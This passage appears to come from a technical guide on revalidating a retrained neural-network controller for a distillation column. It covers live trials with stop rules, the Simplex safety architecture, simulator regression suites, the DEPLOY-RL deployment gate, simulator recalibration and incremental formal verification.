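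Under this criterion, an operator who stopped the controller before day 30 would also have made the trial fail. One of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in unexpected ways, and the staff member does not suggest that the 30-day target held them back. With a written stop rule, they would have known when they could stop it without having to call.

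For version B, such a rule could return control to version A if purity stays below specification for 30 minutes, the pressure comes within 5% of its trip point, or the temperature swings by more than 0.4 °C for ten minutes. The engineers have to set these numbers before the trial starts, as they would for a gate. The shift supervisor should also be able to end the trial without giving a reason.

A trial with narrow limits doesn't test how the controller responds to large upsets, and the limits can make an upset worse. If the column needs a 20% cut in steam, a controller allowed to cut only 2% will sit at its limit while the pressure rises. The trial's rules should therefore require a switch back to version A once version B has spent a few minutes at a limit. The engineers can widen the range in steps, say from 2% to 5% after a quiet week, but they will rarely see a major upset during the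 trial.

Short trials also can't measure small savings reliably. If daily steam use varies by 5% for reasons unrelated to the controller, engineers would need about 100 days with each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2% difference. With one week each, the difference would have to be about 7.5% for them to have the same chance. A two-week trial is long enough to show that the retrained controller is unstable or clearly wasteful, but too short to confirm that it reduces steam use by a few percent.

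### One column before its twin

A plant with two similar columns can install version B on one and leave version A on the other. Both columns then get the same weather and often the same feed, which removes much of the daily variation from the comparison. If version B fails, half the production continues.

Twin columns always differ slightly, so the engineers should first record both under version A. Suppose the first column used 3% more steam than the second during that period, and uses 1% less after switching to version B. The update then saved about four percentage points, whereas comparing the columns only after the switch would show a saving of one. The columns may also affect each other. If both draw steam from the same boiler and version B oscillates, it would disturb the pressure in the shared pipe, and version A would have to react on the other column.

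Few industrial accounts come close to this. Yokogawa (2025) describes how several FKDPP controllers took over the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were trained and evaluated on a simulator, then rolled out in three phases, moving from one section of the process to the next. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. A phased rollout limits how much can go wrong at once, but the sections do different jobs, so success in one is much weaker evidence about the next than success on a twin would be. Fadhili, like Yokkaichi, was also a first installation, and neither plant has published a comparison of an old and a retrained version running side by side.

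### Simplex: a limit that depends on the state of the plant

Fixed limits are crude because they ignore the state of the plant. A 2% limit blocks a large steam cut when the column is steady and could easily recover from a mistake, but permits a small increase when the pressure is already close to its trip point. Since the 1990s, control engineers have had a method that ties the limit to the plant's state.

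In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe the simplex architecture as a way to introduce upgrades while the system keeps running. They demonstrated it on a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition system, which deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The best-known version of the idea is in co-author Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

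In an upgrade, the candidate is the high-performance controller. It runs alongside a trusted controller, which engineers have verified, and a decision module, which selects between the two controllers.

1. Before the upgrade, engineers define the unsafe states and work out the recoverable region, i.e. all the states from which the trusted controller can keep the plant safe from then on.
2. In every control cycle, the decision module reads the state of the plant and the candidate's proposed move.
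3. It predicts the state that this move would produce by the next cycle.
4. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the module sends the move to the plant.
5. If the predicted state is outside, the module discards the move and the trusted controller takes over.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, write the conditions compactly. With $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows state $s$ after action $a$, $\beta(s)$ for the trusted controller's action and $U$ for the unsafe states, the recoverable region $R$ is the largest set for which

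$$s\in R\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R,\qquad R\cap U=\emptyset$$

The candidate may take action $a$ in state $s$ only if the next state, $f(s,a)$, is in $R$, the set of states from which the trusted controller can recover the plant. If the plant starts in $R$, every permitted action keeps it there, so the trusted controller can still recover it one cycle later. This argument doesn't depend on how the candidate works, which makes it attractive for a network that nobody can interpret.

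In many designs, $R$ is an ellipsoid around the target state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes such a design, where any unverified controller may act while the state $x$, measured from the target, stays inside the ellipsoid. The decision module can measure the margin with a single number, $x^{T}Px$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix. This number is zero at the target and grows towards the boundary.

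Suppose the column's interlock trips at 3.0 bar and the trusted controller responds to trouble by cutting the steam to its minimum. Heat already in the column then raises the pressure further, by roughly as much as three minutes of rise at the current rate. A state is therefore recoverable if the pressure plus three times its rate of rise per minute is below 3.0 bar. The pressure is now 2.70 bar and rising at 0.05 bar a minute, which gives 2.85 bar. Version B proposes more steam, which would bring the column to 2.77 bar, rising at 0.09 bar a minute, after one cycle. That gives 3.04 bar, so the module rejects the move, even though 2.77 bar is well below the trip point.

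The trusted controller could be the old one, kept installed to take over whenever the new one might break a safety condition. Kloos and Majumdar study this arrangement in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*. For version B the old controller would be version A, but version A is itself a neural network, and its record comes mostly from the old reboiler. A simpler fallback, such as minimum steam with all the condensed product returned to the column, is easier to verify. The column makes no product in that state, so every unnecessary switch costs money.

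The first step takes the most work. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the method to deep-learning controllers, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case. In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, Ferreira and Krogh (1998) trained neural networks to estimate the regions and tested the approach on the level control of a submerged vessel. This reduces the analysis needed, but the protection then depends on another learned model.

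The region also goes out of date when the plant changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work correctly after a physical failure, because the failure changes the dynamics it was designed for. A new reboiler is an improvement, but it changes the dynamics too. The engineers must therefore recompute the region after the shutdown that prompted the retraining. Otherwise the module will approve version B's moves using a region computed for the old equipment.

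Simplex also has smaller difficulties. Both the trusted controller and the decision module must run in every cycle, so a crashed computer removes the protection and leaves only the interlock. Abrupt switches can disturb a sensitive process, so *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the full state of the system, but nobody measures the composition on most of a distillation column's dozens of trays. Simplex guards only against the states that engineers have declared unsafe, so a version B that wasted steam well inside the region would keep control indefinitely.

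Engineers can still use a Simplex trial for revalidation by measuring how often the module has to intervene. From the logs, they can calculate how often the module would have rejected version A's moves in the same weeks. If version B's intervention rate is much higher, the update has made the controller worse near the limits, even though the column was not harmed.

### Retraining under Simplex protection in 2019

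In the original design, a candidate that proposed an unrecoverable move stayed off until a person re-enabled it, and its mistake went uncorrected. Phan and colleagues added a way to retrain it. While the trusted controller runs the plant, the neural network keeps computing moves in shadow mode, and a simulation predicts the effect of each one. The network trains on these predictions, with a heavy penalty for any move that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. The network regains control when the plant is far enough from the region's boundary, or when a simulation shows that the network would keep the plant inside the region for a set number of steps.

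The main test used a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. The module intervenes if a move would bring the nearest obstacle within 41 cm, and the trusted controller then brakes. The 41 cm consists of 20 cm to brake from the top speed of 0.8 m/s, a safety distance of 20 cm, and 1 cm for blind spots. After 5 million steps of initial training, the rover drove 10,000 times from random starting points, and the module intervened in 456 of these runs. The trusted controller was in charge for 70,974 steps, and each of those steps gave the network one update.

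Phan and colleagues then tested four saved versions of the network, each without the Simplex protection, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network proposed an unrecoverable move | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Rover ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Rover reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
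| Average return (higher is better) | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

The final version was better on every measure. The version with 20,000 updates proposed fewer unrecoverable moves than the original, but it ran out of time more often and had a worse average return, so Phan and colleagues' statement that performance rose with the number of updates isn't quite right for that version. A plant that stopped retraining at that point would have had a safer but less effective controller, which would have passed a check that covered only safety.

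In a second test, a controller delivered insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained that controller, so it had a lot of room to improve.

The experiments are old, the rover's network had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and the rover met the same obstacles in training and testing. The simulation used to judge the shadow moves exactly matched the simulated world. A plant's simulator never matches the plant exactly, and the match is worst just after a shutdown, so retraining on its predictions could teach a controller to avoid harmless moves or make harmful ones.

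In a side experiment in the same paper, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling unrecoverable moves while training networks on a simulated pendulum. In one, the trusted controller's move replaced the network's, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own move, with a penalty attached. After a million steps, networks trained on the replacements still proposed an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with the penalty never did. The result was the same for two different learning algorithms. The logs of a Simplex trial on the column would contain the same kind of replacement, because the historian (the plant's database of measurements) normally stores only the flows that the valves received. Engineers who want to train the next version on those logs should also save every move that the module rejected and the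 state each would have led to.

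## Can regression tests in a simulator decide whether an update goes live?

A live trial with narrow limits seldom includes a major upset, and nobody would shut off the column's cooling water just to test version B. In a simulator, the engineers can shut it off as often as they like, run both versions through the same failure, and read the results the next morning. If those results were enough to decide whether a new version goes live, the plant could skip months of staged testing after every update.

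### What goes into a regression suite

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state of the simulator plus a key that fixes every random number in the run. A separate rule marks the run as a pass or a fail. Two controllers run on the same test case are exposed to the same noise and faults, so any difference in the result comes from the controllers.

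For the column, a suite could include cases like these (the limits are invented, and the interlock trips at 3.0 bar as before):

| Scenario | Source | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Feed drops by 20% in five minutes | Recorded disturbance | Purity back in specification within 40 minutes |
| Cooling water fails for ten minutes | Past incident | Pressure stays below 2.95 bar; steam starts to fall within two minutes |
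| Cold start | Start-up records | Product in specification within six hours; no trip |
| Purity analyser freezes at its last value | Simulated sensor fault | True purity stays in specification for an hour |
| Feed at the richest mixture the column was designed for | Edge of the operating range | Purity in specification; steam valve travels at most 1.5 times as far as under version A |

Valve travel is the total distance the valve moves in either direction, $\sum_t |u_t-u_{t-1}|$. It shows whether a candidate keeps the purity steady by moving the valve excessively.

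Recorded disturbances take extra work to use because the historian stores how the column behaved under version A. Feeding those old temperatures to version B would only repeat shadow mode, so engineers need to recover the disturbance itself. In the small model used earlier to illustrate shadow mode, the temperature deviation follows $y_{t+1}=y_t+0.5\,u_t+d_t$, so they can solve for $d_t$. Suppose the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.5 °C above target while version A cut the steam by 0.2% of its range. The disturbance was then 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 °C. A candidate that cuts the steam by 0.4% in the same situation would leave the temperature 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.4 °C above target. On a real column, the unknown is often the feed composition, and engineers have to search for a composition history that makes the simulator reproduce the old readings. Any error in the simulator causes an error in that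 history.

The pass criteria should also cover the controller's actions during the test. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), which concerns software agents, notes that checks on the recorded sequence of actions catch dropped steps that checks on the outcome alone can miss. On the column, version B might wait six minutes before cutting the steam and still keep the pressure below 2.95 bar, only because the simulated failure ended in time. The two-minute rule in the table would catch this delay. Such rules can also fail a candidate that responds differently but just as well, so engineers should add one only where they can name the physical reason for it.

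### Why 197 passes can be worse than 196

Suppose version A passes 196 of the suite's 200 scenarios and version B passes 197. Version A passes all three scenarios that version B fails.

| | Version B passes | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 193 | 3 |
| Version A fails | 4 | 0 |

Version B fixes all four of version A's failures but adds three new ones, so its score is higher. If the four were slow recoveries after a feed change and the three are losses of cooling water, version B is still the worse controller.

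An update often improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compares successive versions of a web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites, on 150 ordinary tasks with three random seeds each. Every update had both effects. The last one gained 48 successes and lost 33, a net gain of 15.

A small overall drop can also be misleading. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen robot policies by changing the environment while the robot was working. SmolVLA's success rate fell the least, by 11 percentage points, but it had succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed runs, and the change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. The same calculation works when the policy changes instead of the environment, so a gate should measure lost passes as a share of the tests the incumbent passed.

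Rejecting every candidate with a regression can be too strict. If each of version A's 196 passes had an independent 1% chance of flipping for a trivial reason, such as a pressure peak that moves from 2.94 to 2.96 bar, a good candidate would get through only 14% of the time. The engineers can avoid most of these rejections by recording the margin in each scenario as well as the verdict. They can then allow no regressions in scenarios that could end at the interlock, and require a written explanation for every other regression. A general allowance for regressions is riskier, as the robot study by Zhang and colleagues showed with its ten-point margin.

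Engineers choose regression scenarios because they are difficult or dangerous, so passing all 200 would not establish a failure rate either. If the scenarios were instead a random sample of what the column will face, 200 passes would show with 95% confidence that the controller fails in less than 1.5% of cases. To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to specify how often each condition occurs and draw test conditions accordingly.

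### DEPLOY-RL: a gate that can refuse to decide

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that uses regression tests in a simulator to decide whether a controller update for a continuous process goes live. The gate starts from a "deployment contract", which specifies the distribution of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5%), the accepted risk of a wrong approval (10%) and the conventional controller to fall back on. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, for example with noisy sensors, delays or drift.

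Each simulated run receives a score

$$f = 1-\left(0.5\,v+0.3\,c+0.2\,\frac{t}{H}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures how bad the worst outcomes are, $t$ is the recovery time and $H$ the length of the run. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. Because the score is a weighted sum, one strength can make up for another weakness. A run with a violation rate of 20% loses 0.1 and still passes if the other two terms cost no more than 0.1. A plant would do better to set a separate limit for each, as in the suite above.

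#### Searching near the edge

Engineers learn little from most simulated runs. If version B easily handles a two-minute delay in the analyser's readings but fails badly at twenty minutes, more runs at either delay hardly help. The engineers need to know at what delay between the two it starts to fail.

DEPLOY-RL finds this boundary with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After 50 initial runs, the search favours conditions that are likely under the contract and have a predicted score close to 0.8 with large uncertainty. It therefore does little testing around boundaries in conditions that almost never occur in the plant. The search took 152 runs per controller on average, compared with 185, 280 and 320 for three competing gates.

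#### The conformal bound in steps

These runs are deliberately concentrated near the boundary, so their failure rate would greatly overstate the controller's. DEPLOY-RL instead uses conformal calibration, which measures a predictor's errors on known cases and adds a safety margin to its next prediction.

1. A small neural network, the certifier, reads a summary of the search and gives the controller a risk score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. It has learned to do this from 200 other controllers.
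2. The certifier also scores a separate set of 500 controllers. Fresh simulations, with conditions drawn from the contract, show which of them are really unsafe.
3. For each unsafe controller, the shortfall is $1-\hat p$, the amount by which the certifier underestimated the risk. For a safe controller it is zero.
4. The margin $q$ is the 451st of the 500 shortfalls, sorted from smallest to largest.
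5. The gate deploys a new controller if $\hat p+q$ is at most 0.05 and rejects it if $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05. In any other case it abstains, and a conventional PID or predictive controller runs the plant.

Suppose 100 of the 500 controllers are unsafe and the 451st shortfall is 0.02. A new controller with a risk score of 0.01 goes live, because its score plus the shortfall is 0.03, which is within the limit. A score of 0.04 leads to abstention, and a score of 0.30 leads to rejection.

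An unsafe controller can pass the gate only if the certifier scores it at 0.05 or less. Its shortfall is then at least 0.95, which is always more than $q$. If the new controller is like a random draw from the pool that supplied the other 500, the probability that its shortfall exceeds the 451st is at most 10%. The gate guarantees only this bound, which holds however good or bad the certifier is. If the certifier is poor, $q$ is large and the gate deploys nothing.

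The 10% is a limit on the chance that a controller is both unsafe and deployed. If only 40% of candidates passed the gate, up to a quarter of the deployed controllers could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. Plant operators will care more about the share of deployed controllers that are unsafe, which Jang and colleagues measured in their experiments.

#### Results on two simulated plants

The researchers tested the DEPLOY-RL gate on a company's digital twin of a papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 21 built-in disturbances. Averaged over the two, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other method in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL decided on 88.6% of the controllers and abstained on the rest, while the other method decided on 79.8%.

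DEPLOY-RL's advantage is smaller in a second comparison, in which every gate had to decide on 85% of the controllers. DEPLOY-RL let through 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for a gate that uses an older boundary search and isn't included in the main comparison. The reduction is a third instead of a half, which is still worthwhile.

Much of the protection comes from the option to abstain. When Jang and colleagues removed it, unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% when they removed the targeted search and 8.2% when they removed the weighting by the contract. Abstaining also carries some risk, because the fallback is a robust predictive controller, and a controller of that type had a failure figure of 11.2% in the same comparison. For an update, the controller already in use could also be the fallback if it still works on the changed equipment.

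With a 5% failure allowance, a controller that fails in every loss of cooling water can also count as safe if those losses make up only 2% of the contract's conditions. The remedy is to run the fixed suite as well, with no regressions allowed in the dangerous scenarios, or to write a separate contract for each dangerous upset.

### Does a retrained controller fit the calibration pool?

The guarantee requires the new controller and the 500 calibration controllers to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new one is therefore as likely as any other to have the largest shortfall. Jang and colleagues produced their pool of controllers from 18 combinations of hyperparameters and 28 random seeds. They list selection bias and "non-stationary training" among the violations of this assumption.

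Version B would probably violate it, because its training data come from the new reboiler, while a pool built for version A would come from the old one. Engineers might also fine-tune version B from version A's weights, or train ten candidates and pick the best. A plant therefore can't calibrate the gate before the first rollout and use the same margin for every later update.

The engineers could build a new pool the same way they built version B. They would retrain many controllers on the new data with different seeds, starting from version A's weights if version B did, and test them all in a simulator of the current equipment. If version B was the best of ten, each member of the pool would also have to be the best of ten. Jang and colleagues require at least 50 calibration controllers, so even the smallest pool would then take 500 training runs. That could be practical for a small network,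 since all the experiments in their paper took about 200 hours on one graphics card. It would be much harder with a slow, detailed simulator.

Even with a proper pool, the bound would describe the average result of a training recipe, not version B in particular. It also would not show whether version B had lost an ability that version A had. Version B could pass the gate while failing in 4% of conditions, even if version A failed in only 1%.

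The contract may also be wrong. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, more than four times the original figure, though regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues describe their method as a gate, not a complete answer to the gap between simulation and reality, and advise users to check the digital twin, recalibrate regularly and use shadow mode. A plant that uses the gate therefore has little reason to skip shadow mode.

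Changing the controller can change the data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that every update breaks exchangeability when the surroundings react to the controller, so they widen the safety margin by a bound on that reaction. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe older policy in *Conformal Policy Control* to limit how aggressively an untested policy may act.

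### Exact replay of protected behaviour

A different kind of gate admits an update only if it leaves recorded successful runs unchanged. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* on simulated humanoid robots that must keep performing a movement after a push.

Their method adds corrections as separate skills without retraining the original controller. It searches for a push that makes the robot fail, then for a correction that would have prevented the failure. An entry rule uses the robot's observations to determine when the new skill may act. The rule must accept the states in which the correction helped and reject every state recorded during the protected successful runs. The update goes live in the simulation only if the robot recovers without outside help and every protected run comes out exactly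 as before.

This works because a protected run begins in the same state as before, and if the new skill stays off there, the controller makes the same move and a deterministic simulator produces the same next state. The skill stays off in that state too, and so on to the end of the run. This argument covers only the recorded runs, so Li and colleagues also tested the controller on pushes they had withheld from the search.

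The original controllers passed 60 of 192 withheld tests, 48 for each of two movements on each of two simulated robots. After two rounds of updates on each movement, the controllers passed 122, including all the original 60. One condition got worse after the first round on one movement, but the second round fixed it.

Li and colleagues measured the downside of this protection by refitting the entry rules without the protected successes. The robots recovered in 33 more withheld tests but failed 11 that they had passed with the protection. Eight of the previously protected runs also failed. The unprotected version passed 144 withheld tests and the protected version passed 122, so a gate based only on the number of passes in those tests would select the unprotected version. With a less strict version, which protected only the runs that had changed during replay, the robots still failed all 33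 of the tests gained by removing the protection.

Repeat runs were less successful. Two further series on one movement improved from 25 to 29 and from 25 to 30 passes out of 48, but neither admitted a second update. The method can only target failures that the original controller shares, so it cannot repair damage caused by one of its own skills. A plant using this method would need a separate procedure to correct or remove a skill that acts when it shouldn't.

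Version B could not pass an exact replay. Li and colleagues point out that retraining changes every trajectory slightly and leaves no list of what has changed, so engineers have to repeat all the tests. After the reboiler replacement, even version A would no longer reproduce its old runs. Exact replay is better suited to testing an addition that supplies something the controller lacks. For instance, the engineers could keep version A frozen and add a correction for the loss of cooling water. They could then prove in a deterministic simulator that the correction changes nothing in the recorded start-ups and feed changes.

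For a retrained network, engineers could use a tolerance instead. In each protected scenario, they might require version B's pressure to differ from version A's by no more than 0.02 bar, and its steam flow by no more than 2% of the flow range. This would allow small changes in the weights but catch a different response to an upset. It would also block improvements, so the protected set should contain only scenarios in which version A's behaviour is still right for the new reboiler.

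### Tests that go stale and tests that candidates learn

A scenario that exposed a weakness in one version of a controller may not be difficult for later versions. Betten and colleagues studied this in four small computer games. In one set of experiments, they collected situations in which a single policy failed and ran 20 similarly strong policies on them. In Space Invaders, about 88% of the other policies also failed on average. In Breakout, only about a quarter did, so most of the tests concerned a weakness peculiar to one policy.

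Some of the tests may also have been impossible. In one set of Space Invaders cases, only 38% could be passed by any of the policies used for checking, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest had no solution. A test of the column could be impossible too. If the cooling water fails while the steam valve is stuck open, the controller cannot keep the pressure down and only the interlock can help, so engineers learn nothing about version B when it fails such a test.

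Betten and colleagues' remedy is to choose tests with a group of policies. They keep a case only if at least one policy passes it, prefer cases that many policies fail, and spread the selection over different kinds of behaviour. The other policies failed these tests more often than tests taken from one policy's failures, by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. The study counts only failures within the first ten steps of a game, so the figures don't carry over to a plant where an upset develops over an hour, but the selection rule does. A plant could run each proposed scenario with version A, version B, a few retrained controllers and the conventional fallback, and review any scenario that none of them can pass.

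The suite also loses value when engineers use it to improve the candidate. Suppose a faulty controller has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers retrain with new seeds until one passes, there is a 65% chance that a faulty controller gets through within ten attempts. This can happen without anyone cheating, because each failed test is a reason to adjust the training. After enough adjustments, a pass mainly shows that the controller can handle those 200 scenarios.

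The controller needs to train on some of the old upsets to avoid forgetting how to respond, so the engineers can divide them between the training data and the test suite by event. If the records contain six losses of cooling water, four can go into the training data and two into the suite. Splitting by individual minutes would put parts of the same event in both. A small set of scenarios should also be withheld until the final test, and the log should show how many candidates have already taken that test. The engineers learn something about these scenarios each time a candidate fails, so they need to replace some of them from time to time. New incidents are a good source of replacements.

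### Checking the simulator after the plant has changed

All of these tests depend on the simulator responding as the plant does. After the shutdown, the column has a clean reboiler, but the simulator may still model the fouled one.

In the small temperature model, a controller that sets $u_t=-k\,y_t$ multiplies each deviation by $1-0.5k$. With $k=3.5$ the factor is −0.75, so the temperature oscillates but settles. If the new reboiler gives 30% more heat for the same steam, 0.5 becomes 0.65 and the factor becomes −1.275. A candidate with this setting would pass in the old simulator, but on the real column its oscillations would grow by more than a quarter each minute. A good candidate can also fail in an outdated simulator. For example, a controller trained for the stronger reboiler might recover too slowly when simulated with the weaker one.

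The simulator therefore needs its own update and test. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for the prediction model inside a digital twin.

1. A detector watches for signs that the model no longer matches the process.
2. When it raises an alarm, a copy of the model trains on a new batch of data while the existing model stays in use.
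3. Both models then predict a further batch that neither has seen, and the procedure takes the difference between their errors at each time step.
4. It resamples these differences 10,000 times in short blocks, because errors in neighbouring time steps tend to be alike. The new model takes over only if its average error is lower at the 5% significance level.
5. After three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and call in a person.

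This was tested on a simulated metal printer whose material gradually changed. The controller used the model's predictions to keep the pool of molten metal from getting too deep. The depth exceeded its upper limit in 15.5% of time steps with checked updates, 18% with unchecked updates at every step, and 46% with no updates. None of the methods fully restored the intended performance, so a model can pass the test and still not be good enough. A plant should add an absolute requirement, such as a maximum error in predicted pressure.

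For the column, lower prediction error is also weak evidence because a simulator refitted to logs recorded under feedback control can predict well and still get the effect of steam wrong. The engineers can check this by making a few small, deliberate step changes in the steam flow and comparing the measured and simulated responses. Jang and colleagues included step responses when they checked their papermaking twin against production data.

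A rule for power stations follows similar reasoning. According to *NERC MOD 026 2 requirements*, a page from the equipment vendor GE Vernova, reproducing the unit's response to a grid disturbance is no longer enough for a generator model. The owner must also document that the model's site-specific parameters match the design and settings of the equipment now in operation.

A candidate trained and tested in the same simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors and score well because of them. Testing in a second simulator reduces this risk, especially if engineers build that one from design data and fit the training simulator to the logs. It would not help with an error that both share, such as a wrong reboiler specification. Chen and colleagues warn that a simulated check of the whole control loop is only as reliable as the simulator, so a plant still needs shadow mode and a limited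 live trial after the gate.

Nuclear power stations have long treated simulator accuracy as a continuing duty, because their operators train and take examinations on simulated control rooms. The US rule (eCFR) requires performance tests throughout a simulator's life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) dropped an earlier requirement for plants to certify their simulators and submit routine reports, and relied on other duties to keep the simulators accurate. Plants must keep test results for four years and correct any discrepancies they find.

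The deadlines for nuclear training simulators are too long for a controller gate. In a clarification of the 2009 simulator standard, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) explains that a plant has 12 months after a later update of its design data to decide whether the simulator needs a change. (The current edition, ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), was reaffirmed in 2024.) In the meantime, an instructor can tell trainees about a known mismatch, but a gate would give the wrong result. The engineers on the column should therefore finish checking the simulator before they test version B.

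Version A then has to run the whole suite again, because its 196 passes came from a simulator of the old equipment. Suppose it now passes only 188. If version B fails some of the eight scenarios that version A no longer passes, a strict comparison with version A would not count those failures as regressions, although it would have before the shutdown. The engineers should therefore require version B to pass the dangerous scenarios whether or not version A does, so that a change in the plant cannot lower the standard for its controller.

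## Can a safety proof for the old version carry over to the new one?

Passing every scenario in a regression suite leaves the cases between the scenarios untested. A controller that copes with a ten-minute loss of cooling water and with a twenty-minute one could still fail at fifteen. Formal verification covers such gaps by proving a property for every input in a region at once. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, define the task for a network $f$, a set of inputs $D_{in}$ and a set of safe outputs $D_{out}$. The verifier has to prove that

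$$f(x)\in D_{out}\quad\text{for every }x\in D_{in}$$

For the invented column, engineers might want to prove that version A never requests more than 30% of full steam flow when the pressure is 2.9 bar or more, whatever the other 29 tags read within their normal ranges.

### How a proof covers every input

Nobody can try every combination of thirty readings, so many verifiers push whole ranges through the network, layer by layer. Cheng and Yan illustrate this with part of a small network. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and its units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero:

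$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\quad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1+x_2),\quad n_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

$$n_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1+2n_2-n_3)$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are each at most 3, and $n_3$ is at least 0, so $n_4$ is at most 6 + 6 = 12. If the limit on $n_4$ is 15, this completes the proof.

The true maximum is 6, because $n_1$ and $n_2$ are never both large for the same inputs. With a limit of 10, the range method would fail to prove a true property. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of a fault unless the verifier finds a real input that breaks the limit. Exact methods avoid such failures by treating the two cases of each ReLU separately, but every extra unit can double the number of combinations.

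Retraining voids the proof because the 3, the 3 and the 12 were all calculated from the old weights. The property may still hold, but someone has to prove it again. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) measured how often properties still hold after retraining. They retrained 42 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with one verified property, and 5 lost it. Two image classifiers lost all 50 of their verified properties, while a network that predicts income kept all 10 of its own. Pham and Sun suspect that the losses depend on how much the new data differ from the old. The image classifiers had to learn new kinds of picture, which is a bigger change than retraining a controller on data from a clean reboiler.

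### Reusing the bounds of each layer

Cheng and Yan's method for a fine-tuned network keeps the old ranges and checks whether they still hold with the new weights. Suppose fine-tuning raises the two weights of 2 in the formula for $n_4$ to 2.1. Based on the stored ranges, $n_4$ could now reach 12.6, which exceeds the old bound of 12, so this layer fails the check. The verifier can then analyze both layers together with an exact method, which finds a maximum of 6.3, so the old bound still holds.

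If every layer passes, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves only a layer or two, and all the checks can run in parallel. If one fails for good, the verifier has to compute wider ranges from that layer onwards until they fit inside the old ones again. In the worst case they never do, and the verifier has to verify the whole network from scratch.

Cheng and Yan tried carrying over a safety proof for the last layers of a vision network that steers a one-tenth-scale car. After four successive rounds of fine-tuning, the slowest check took 4% to 38% as long as the original proof.

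They also reuse a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. In their example the constant is 100 and the new inputs lie at most 0.02 from the old ones, so the output can move at most 2 beyond its proven range of 1 to 8. The widened range, −1 to 10, still fits within limits of ±10. This would help if version A received a slightly richer feed than its proof assumed, but it does not help with version B, because the constant applies only to version A's weights.

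### Reusing the search

Exact verifiers save time by splitting cases only where they must. If the ranges are too loose to complete the proof, the verifier picks one ReLU, handles its positive and zero cases separately, and splits again wherever the proof still fails, forming a tree of splits. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) start the proof for the updated network from the old tree, after removing the splits that had hardly helped. In their worked example, a proof from scratch needs nine range calculations, a proof from the old tree needs five, and a proof from the pruned tree needs three. The result is a full proof for the new network because the verifier does all of these calculations with the new weights.

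The average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for collision-avoidance networks. At those speeds, a proof that took ten hours from scratch would still take roughly three or four hours.

The old tree is useful for guiding the new proof only if the two networks are similar. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a technique for networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. Version B would qualify if the engineers made it by lightly fine-tuning version A. If they trained it from random weights, its hidden units would have no particular relation to version A's, and the old splits would be little better than guesses.

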